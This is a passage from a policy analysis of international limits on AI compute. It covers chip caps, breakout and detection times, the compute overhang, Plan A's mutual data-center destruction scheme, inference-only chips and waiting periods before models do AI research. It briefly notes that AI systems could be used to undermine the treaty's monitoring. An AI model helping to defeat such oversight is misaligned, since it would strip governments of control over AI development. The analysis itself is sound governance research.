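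These caps apply to convertible chips, which make up 24% to 68% of a country's stock under the earlier assumptions. A cap of 130,000 on convertible chips therefore allows a total stock of 190,000 to 540,000. The United States would have to give up more than 96% of the chips it had at the end of 2025, and China between 63% and 93%. New production would also quickly exceed such a cap. According to Epoch AI, the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 came to 2 million H100-equivalents, or 130,000 about every six days.

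### How fast the cap would have to fall

If the cap stayed at 130,000, breakout would soon take less than 180 days. If better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold in a year, the 150-day run would take 50 days and the whole breakout would take 80. After a tenfold cut, breakout would take 45 days. Gan's window shrinks in a similar way, though mainly because chips accumulate. To keep breakout at 180 days, the two states would have to lower the cap as fast as algorithms improved.

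| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cap after 1 year | Cap after 2 years | Time until the cap is 10,000 | Time until it is 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 65,000 | 33,000 | 3.7 years | 13 years |
| 3× | 43,000 | 14,000 | 2.3 years | 8.2 years |
| 10× | 13,000 | 1,300 | 1.1 years | 3.9 years |
| 50× | 2,600 | 52 | 8 months | 2.3 years |

Someone has to decide when to lower the limit and by how much. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts regularly revise compute thresholds using broad capability tests. The panel would lower the threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models had needed. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body change limits immediately in an emergency. The change would last 30 days, after which the United States and China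 would have to approve it.

Both procedures suit a limit on training runs, which governments can lower by changing a rule. A falling cap on chips would require governments to scrap or shut down working machines every year.

### The compute overhang

Chips that countries build up during a period of restraint would speed up a race if the restraint ended. This stock is a compute overhang, and in a July 2026 essay Forethought calls it "dry tinder". The essay criticizes Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed US–China deal, which would hold back software while computing power kept growing. It gives the main argument for capping chips early:

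1. In Plan A's scenario, the world's stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030, so by 2033 it is roughly 100 times as large.
2. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.
3. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so the explosion would run 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast.
4. If it would have taken a year without the extra chips, it would now take about two weeks.

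By 2040 the stock would have grown another hundredfold and the same explosion would take less than a day.

The growth rate comes from a scenario and the fivefold speedup comes from a model of AI progress, so neither input is a measurement. The scenario's growth rate is about twice as fast as recent growth. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock grew at that rate, it would be about 16 times as large after three years of restraint. For the speedup, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of open research questions, gives a best guess of sixfold for the effect of a tenfold change, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. It attributes most of the uncertainty to the current rate of software progress. The next table shows how an explosion that would otherwise have lasted a year would change.

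| Speedup from ten times the compute | Stock grows 16-fold | Stock grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5× | 82 days | 30 days |
| 5× | 53 days | 15 days |
| 6× | 43 days | 10 days |
| 8× | 30 days | 6 days |

The one-day figure for 2040 is unreliable because it applies an estimate for tenfold changes to a 10,000-fold change. Some work, such as the steps of reinforcement learning, also has to be done in sequence no matter how many chips are available. But the argument doesn't depend on a breakout that fast. State B takes 75 days to respond, so in all but one of the cases in the table it would be too late even if it learned of the breakout on the first day.

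How much the overhang matters also depends on what would happen without it. Forethought points out that for someone already 99% sure that an intelligence explosion would kill everyone, a faster one is hardly worse. The overhang does the most harm if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion. The build-up of chips would also give more countries and companies enough to start one.

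The essay argues for capping first because a cap is easier to reverse than a buildout. A government could lift the cap later if that proves safe, although building and bringing more chips online would take time. If it built first, it would have to destroy enormously valuable data centers and chip factories to impose a cap later, against the resistance of everyone who owned or used them. Forethought leans towards capping first, without being sure that it is safer. The AI Futures Project lists a version of its own plan that limits compute instead of algorithms as an idea worth working out, and expects it to be easier to enforce.

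### MIRI's limit of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues propose a much lower number for a different purpose. Under their draft agreement, nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are joined by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on one job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few private individuals. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the draft bans training.

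Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and either declare it or move it into a declared facility. They would then update a register of chips at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Most large data centers could stay where they are, with their current owners and with inspectors on site. The drafters chose a limit of 16 partly because smaller clusters are so hard to find, but they acknowledge that it might have to fall to eight.

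This scheme limits how many chips a country may keep unmonitored, while monitored halls could hold millions. It therefore works mainly by shortening the delay before a breakout is detected. If inspectors reported a breakout on its first day, State B would need breakout to take only 75 days instead of 135, with no safety margin in either case. The cap from the formula would then rise from about 186,000 chips to 433,000.

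That is still far below the American stock. With 3.5 million convertible chips, the United States could expel the inspectors, spend 30 days on conversion and complete 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training less than a week later. Scher and colleagues concede that if states dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild and would be much easier to stop. But they prefer to keep existing AI services running and rely on monitoring and the will to enforce the agreement. The draft also lets its governing council limit yearly chip production to prevent a rapid breakout.

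### What to cap

A cap on a country's total convertible stock is the only cap that follows directly from the formula. It is also the most disruptive, because it takes away chips that companies already use.

A limit on new production is easier to enforce. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. But the existing stock would shrink only as chips wore out over several years. A generous limit would do very little. In Plan A, according to Rodriguez and Cox, countries use tradable permits to hold growth to one doubling a year. That is only slightly slower than the recent 2.5-fold growth in sales. If the chip stock doubled and algorithms improved threefold in a year, the same training run would then take a sixth as long.

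Other proposals limit the size of a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten list two with hard ceilings of 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. At 30% utilization, a cluster at the higher ceiling would take 193 days to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The ceiling would protect rivals only while the clusters stayed separate, and a state already breaking the agreement could connect several.

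National shares are the least useful basis for a warning time. If the United States and China both doubled their stocks of compute, their shares would not change, but each could complete a given training run in half the time. Shares address the political problem of who would be ahead if the agreement failed.

| What the limit covers | Effect on the time a large run would take | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
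| Total convertible chips | Sets a minimum, until algorithms improve | Removes chips already in use |
| New production | Slows or stops the decline | Leaves the existing stock |
| Cluster size | Lengthens runs at a single site | A state could join clusters |
| National shares | None | Ignores how many chips there are |

### Costs and replies

The largest drawback of a cap is the loss of AI services. A country that kept 4% of its chips would have to end most of its commercial AI, and its companies would have to write off most of what they had spent on computing clusters. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute would bear the loss first.

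Defenders of a cap can reply that better software lets the same chips serve more customers. If efficiency tripled every year, 4% of the chips could do the work of the old stock in about three years. But the cap would have to fall as algorithms improved. If it fell by two-thirds each year, it would cancel the efficiency gains and service would never recover. The argument is much stronger for a production limit, which would leave today's services running and let them improve.

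A cap could also hold back safety research, which Forethought considers the main drawback of its preferred approach. Developers with plenty of compute can build large models that reason in readable text, but those with less might turn to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people cannot read. Forethought answers that researchers will have to learn to make such models safe eventually, and could begin with help from weaker AI that is easier to control. Scher and colleagues would allow supervised exceptions for work such as safety evaluations. But chips reserved for safety work could be converted to a frontier project as easily as any others, so a cap meant to guarantee 180 days of breakout time has to count them.

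A cap would also be hard to agree on because the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. If both were capped at 130,000 chips, the United States would lose its advantage. If they kept the present ratio and the United States had 130,000, China would have about 18,000 and would need three years for a training run that took the United States five months. Equal warning time requires roughly equal stocks, so negotiators could not give both sides the same warning and also preserve the American lead.

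Forethought worries that Plan A would bring China close to equality and so strengthen its position if the deal collapsed. China would presumably object just as strongly to a ratio that kept it behind. Scher and colleagues suggest that access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses could help persuade states to join. Such access might satisfy a country that wants AI services, but it is less likely to satisfy one that wants to avoid military inferiority.

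Enforcement gets harder as the limits fall. Koopmanschap and Barten define an enforcement breaking point as the threshold at which a policy stops working. They divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the first two to remain feasible under lower limits, because inspectors can monitor each known chip and only a handful of companies supply the essential parts. Finding undeclared chips fails first, because sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings, and concealment would make even larger sites hard to find.

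Once the example cap fell below 10,000, a single site too small for satellites to find reliably could hold more chips than the whole country was allowed. Chip counts are already too imprecise to verify the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that public records would leave on the order of a million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents without a known owner. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of all chips, but that would still leave about 300,000 missing, more than twice the cap.

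Scher and colleagues want to ban research on more efficient general AI because they fear that ordinary home computers would otherwise become dangerous in time. That may be some way off. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites a Plan A estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could organize in secret. But if algorithms improved tenfold a year and the gains carried over to such a scattered network, the share would be 1% or less after one year. A research ban might keep a cap on compute workable for years longer, but it would be hard to enforce because inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can monitor research.

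### Why automated research is harder to cap

A tenfold cut in chips makes a large training run take ten times as long. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, the same cut makes automated research take only five or six times as long. If the figure is five, rivals would have to remove 63% of State A's chips to double the time it needs for automated research, compared with 50% to double the time it needs for a training run.

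A tight cap would still help at first. Cutting State A's chips from a million to 130,000 would lengthen its automated research from 120 days to about 500 in the middle case. But 130,000 chips could still do the work of between 2,000 and 200,000 human researchers, depending on how much thinking the models needed, and this automated research would mainly produce software that gets more out of the same chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate that, once AI can do all AI research, software efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or at least a millionfold, before it reached a limit.

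Automated research would also weaken the cap on training runs. If it made algorithms improve ten times as fast as the tenfold yearly rate, the cap needed to preserve a breakout time of 180 days would fall from 130,000 to 10,000 in about six weeks instead of 1.1 years, which is faster than any international body could dismantle data centers.

The opposing view is that algorithms improve largely because developers keep buying more compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds a model on this assumption. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI can complete. Both the time horizon and compute have grown exponentially since 2019. In the model, the time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of compute, so a cap that stopped compute from growing would eventually stop algorithmic progress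 as well, and the cap would not need to keep falling.

The model can't settle the dispute, because its assumptions rule out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Compute and capability also rose together throughout the period it covers, which makes their effects hard to separate. The missing evidence is how much software progress would slow if developers could no longer run very large experiments, which the AI Futures Project lists among its research questions. Until someone measures this, rivals can use a chip cap to plan for large training runs with some confidence, but they should assume it gives them much less time against a state that already has models able to do most AI research.

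## Lengthening warning time without a cap

Rivals could let civilian compute keep growing and try to protect warning time by making each country's data centers easy for the other to destroy, building data centers that are hard to use for training, or setting rules for how companies use their chips. Some of these measures would add months to a new training run, but most would do little to slow a state that used its existing models for AI research.

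### How Plan A would work

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed proposal of this kind, Plan A, in July 2026. It recommends a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Larsen, a co-author of the plan, wants developing superintelligence to take perhaps a decade instead of one year. In the plan's scenario, the slowdown delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

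In the plan Astral Codex Ten describes, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They locate the existing chips and move nearly all of them into licensed data centers, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work. AI companies keep training and selling models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same pace. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause at models about as capable as the best human experts and spend years using them for safety research.

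Because the stock of chips grows throughout, the deal needs a way to stop a country that breaks it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls the answer "mutually assured compute destruction":

1. The United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China builds its own in Canada.
2. The chips keep running only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from the other country.
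3. If one country breaks the deal, the other stops sending the messages and destroys the data centers within its reach.
4. It loses its own data centers in return, and each country falls back on a reserve of chips in proportion to what it held before the deal.

The choice of Mongolia and Canada is deliberate. The United States could not defend a site in Mongolia against China, but it could destroy the chips before Chinese troops arrived. The project expects that destroying the chips would be more likely and less violent under this arrangement than if each side had to bomb the other's home territory.

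Civilian users would lose some privacy, because auditors would have to check what the chips were doing. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could run services that were fully guaranteed to keep no records. Kokotajlo, another of the plan's authors, replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. Setting up the deal could also be disruptive. The AI Futures Project says that without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its chips until monitoring was ready.

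### Why its authors want compute to grow

The AI Futures Project wants progress to come mostly from more compute and as little as possible from better algorithms, because inspectors can count and guard chips, while algorithms can leak to a secret project. One of the plan's authors estimates that if companies published all their research, secret projects could use about 38% of all AI progress. That estimate assumes that half of the progress comes from algorithms and data, and it would be higher if algorithms contributed more. Plentiful compute also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods.

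In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A*, a team member added that compulsory publication discourages companies from investing in algorithms, since competitors can copy the results. Critics replied that companies would still benefit from being first. One commenter said that Romeo Dean, who also worked on the plan, has conceded that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

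The project doubts that a treaty would last long enough, so it does not propose a complete halt. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* cites the START nuclear treaties, which fell apart after thirty years. If a halt ended the same way, the race would resume with little gained from the delay. Secret AI development also sets a deadline. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's calculation that a country that hid 1.5% of existing chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. The project would favor a full halt if it expected the deal to be stable and thought that stronger models would not help much with safety research.

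The plan's own team puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or badly degrades within ten years at about 50%. One author also estimates a chance of about 20% that a secret project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other countries to act. If the risk of breakdown were the same every year, 50% over ten years would mean 6.7% a year, or 19% over the first three years. By the end of those three years, in the plan's scenario, the world would have about a hundred times as much compute as when the deal began.

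The same author puts the chance of a very good future at 95% if the plan runs well for ten years, 50% under a crude ten-year slowdown enforced by harsh compute caps, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's judgments, and the 95% depends on avoiding the breakdown that the team considers as likely as not. They do explain why the project accepts a growing overhang. The team thinks what researchers can do during the slowdown matters more than how long it lasts.

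### Whether rivals would carry out the threat

In Forethought's essay on the compute overhang, Davidson doubts that destroying compute would work, for reasons that closely match detection delay and response time.

Detection might be too slow once the extra chips had shortened an intelligence explosion to about two weeks. If inspectors needed several days to notice, the offender could finish, or could save its models and methods before it lost the data centers. Davidson also worries that a state with millions of expert-level AIs could use them to undermine the monitoring system, and proposes that AI models everywhere refuse to help.

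Destroying the data centers could also take too long, particularly if the offender had prepared to defend them. Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from its own data centers and the surrounding region. The problem gets harder with more countries. If Europe caught up and built some of its data centers near China, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them, and China might prefer to join Europe in breaking the deal.

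Davidson worries most that a government able to destroy the data centers would choose not to. Under Plan A, a country that discovered a breach could destroy the offender's compute and lose its own, or it could keep its data centers and race. Fear of losing its own data centers therefore discourages the response that is supposed to keep the deal in place. A nuclear standoff differs because the fear of losing one's own cities discourages an attack, which is the intended result.

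Carrying out the threat could even worsen China's position. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, China has 20% of the world's compute and the United States has 35%. The reserves that survive a breakdown follow the old shares, 8% for China and 80% for the United States, so China's compute would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it. The destruction would also have to include chip factories and the robot-run industry that could rebuild them, and by then that industry would be most of the physical economy.

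Davidson raises the idea of letting AI systems attack the data centers automatically when they detect a violation. This would remove the hesitation, but also the last chance to catch a false alarm.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that nobody could be sure when to act. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but the evidence of an AI breakout might be the conflicting opinions of a panel of experts. Plan A also has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In one episode of the scenario, the American and Chinese presidents shout at each other over a new training method until they agree to ban it. A government might also trigger the destruction for unrelated reasons, such as its economy depending less on AI than its rival's.

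The plan offers partial answers. It accepts that growing compute could leave the world worse off than no slowdown at all if the deal collapsed, and therefore calls for putting the means to destroy that compute in place in advance. It argues that neither side would lose much by carrying out the threat, since both would return to reserves agreed beforehand, which could include chips that run only safer models. In reply to the critique, Kokotajlo said that even a loosely organized deal would improve on the present situation, and he invited proposals for better procedures.

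*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing purpose-built monitoring hardware. But monitoring has to become more precise as the stock of chips grows. To rule out a secret project with 100,000 chips, inspectors have to account for all but 0.5% of a stock of 20 million. If the stock grew a hundredfold, they would have to account for all but 0.005%.

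These answers address the violence of a breakdown better than its speed. A government would still have to give up most of its computing power on evidence it had held for only a few days. Plan A could give rivals adequate warning in its first years, when an intelligence explosion would still take months, but the margin of warning time shrinks as chips accumulate.

### Holding hardware still instead

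Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centers and chip factories, then let capability rise slowly through better software. This keeps today's civilian services running without making countries scrap chips, which a cap could require.

For a single training run, hardware and software growth at the same rate shorten breakout equally. Suppose a dangerous run would initially take a year. After two years, it would take 58 days if either the number of chips or the efficiency of algorithms grew 2.5-fold a year while the other stayed constant. The choice of which to slow therefore depends on which kind of growth governments can control, and which they can reverse.

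Hardware is easier to control than algorithms. One commenter on Plan A imagines an American regulator with 200 staff who spend months on a suspicious Indian training method while companies elsewhere copy it. The commenter doubts that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, but trusts governments to control chips and factories. Another commenter thinks heavy restrictions on compute could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Neither commenter gives a calculation for these estimates.

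Software is harder to contain once someone has developed it. Davidson concedes that it would leak to secret projects and suggests favoring algorithms that work only at very large scale, or that run badly on hardware other than the legitimate projects' own. Researchers may not be able to steer their discoveries so precisely.

A more drastic version would dismantle the chip supply chain, including the machines that print advanced chips. The commenter who proposed it expects rebuilding to take 10 to 20 years. One of the plan's authors called the idea "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but worried that 100,000 hidden chips would give a greater advantage in a world with little other compute.

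If only warning time mattered, freezing hardware would be the safer choice. Civilian users would keep their current services, which would improve with better software, but companies could not add capacity to meet new demand. A state that abandoned the freeze would need at least four months to add a new data center, and much longer if it first had to make the chips, but it could start a breakout immediately with the chips it already had.

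### Data centers without fast links

Plan A would also refit the monitored data centers for inference only, partly by removing the back-end network and limiting how fast each rack can send and receive data over the front-end network. A limit of 10 MB a second would rule out ordinary training of a very large model, but perhaps not training methods that need less communication. Inspectors could make those methods harder to use by regularly clearing each rack's memory, but clearing it took about a day in an early test.

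A slowdown of more than a thousandfold would bring little extra benefit. On the AI Futures Project's most optimistic estimate, about 0.1% of the world's chips would remain unmonitored, and those could still train at full speed.

For the invented State A, a 150-day refit would raise the time for a new training run from 203 days to 339. Continued training would be delayed less, because State A could refit only the chips that update the model. Automated research could begin at once and would not need the links until State A trained a new model.

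The limit would barely affect text services, but video generation sends out far more data and might exceed it. Companies would also need other sites to train their next commercial models. Restoring the links would take about five months if the state had to buy and install the equipment. It might take only weeks if the switches were still in the building, so an agreement would have to require their removal.

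### Chips that can only run models

States could instead require that new chips be poor at training. Google's TPU 8i and Meta's MTIA are already partial examples. A stricter design would build one model's weights permanently into the chip, so the chip could run only that model.

An ordinary inference chip accepts new weights, so it could produce the practice attempts for reinforcement learning, but a chip with fixed weights could not, because the weights change after every round. Either kind could do automated research if its model was good enough. Plan A's international body wants publicly released models to be bad at AI research, and fixed-weight chips running such a model would be of little use for automated research. But much of AI research is programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for, and it may be impossible to make a model bad at AI research without also making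 it worse at programming.

A rule for new chips also leaves the old ones in place. If every new chip were inference-only and the total stock grew 2.5-fold a year, general-purpose chips would fall to 40% of the stock after one year and 16% after two, but their number would not fall until they wore out. The United States would still have at least the 3.5 million convertible chips it had at the end of 2025, so the rule would keep new chips from speeding up breakout but would not slow it down.

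Ordinary inference chips would cost users little and might be cheaper to run. Fixed-weight chips would tie customers to one model until their suppliers replaced the hardware. Either restriction would take many months to undo, because a state would have to make new chips.

### A minimum share for customers

Rules on how companies use their chips need no new hardware. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring frontier companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Requiring companies to use all their compute for customers would amount to a pause, which the project sees as a stopgap.

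Auditors inside the companies would check the shares. Companies would have to publish the code and results from that 25%, with limited exceptions, so the auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research. A company that used the 25% to improve its models would be funding work that its competitors could copy. Companies would also agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outsiders, since either could make serving customers a way to produce training data.

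A company that now uses half its compute for research would have a tenth as much for capabilities research, or 5% of its compute. The project assumes that safety research would contribute as much as another 5%, so the effective cut would be fivefold. If ten times the compute makes automated research five times as fast, a fivefold cut would slow it to about a third of its former pace. The project identifies two gaps in the rule: companies could generate training data before it took effect, and their staff could go on making inference more efficient.

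A government that decided to break out could reassign the chips within days, though it would start from a weaker model. If the rule had left State A's best model six months behind where it would otherwise have been, breakout would take 194 days instead of 134.

The rule could also shorten detection delay, because a breakout would take more chips away from customers. State A's customers would lose 41% of their capacity, compared with 18% if half the running chips had been doing research. Before any breakout, civilian users would have more service but wait longer for better models.

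### Waiting periods

Automated research can accelerate because each new model helps to build the next. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits on this process. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh.

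*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new AI model, but they are still short because researchers can continue with the best one already in use, which is only slightly worse.

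Critics of Amodei's proposal want much more. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States stopped alone, which limits how long a US-only rule could last.

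The project's own version would allow AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule has more effect when progress is fast. At the doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic, a nine-month-old model would be as far behind as an 18-month-old model used to be. Auditors would have to judge which uses of a model count as AI research, and the project thinks they could learn to do this.

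Neither version would slow a state that had decided to break out, because the newest model would already exist and staff could put it to work within hours. The rule helps rivals only by leaving the state with a less advanced starting point. Customers would lose little. Anthropic's commitment restricts only research on future models, so a company could still sell a new model during the wait.

### Which routes stay open

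Changes to hardware take months to reverse but mainly obstruct training. Rules on use can slow automated research while a state obeys them, but the state can drop them on the first day of a breakout. Combining the two would cover some of what each misses, though a state with general-purpose chips and a strong model could still begin automated research immediately. The entries below are judgments about a state that has already decided to break out.

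| Measure | New training run | Continued training | Automated research | Cost to civilian users | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually assured compute destruction | Open until the rival destroys the chips | Open until the rival destroys the chips | Open until the rival destroys the chips | Less privacy, and most AI services if the deal fails | None if the rival hesitates |
| Freeze on new hardware | Open with existing chips | Open with existing chips | Open with existing chips | No new capacity | At least 4 months |
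| No fast links between racks | About 4½ months slower | Somewhat slower | Open until it needs a new model | Small for text, larger for video | About 5 months, or weeks if the equipment is on site |
| New chips for inference only | Closed on those chips | Partly open | Open | Small | Many months |
| New chips with fixed weights | Closed on those chips | Closed on those chips | Open unless the model is poor at AI research | One model until the chip is replaced | Many months |
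| 70% of compute for customers | Open, from an older model | Open, from an older model | Open, from an older model | Better models arrive later | Days |
| Wait of 60–90 days | Open | Open | Open, from a slightly older model | Very small | Hours |
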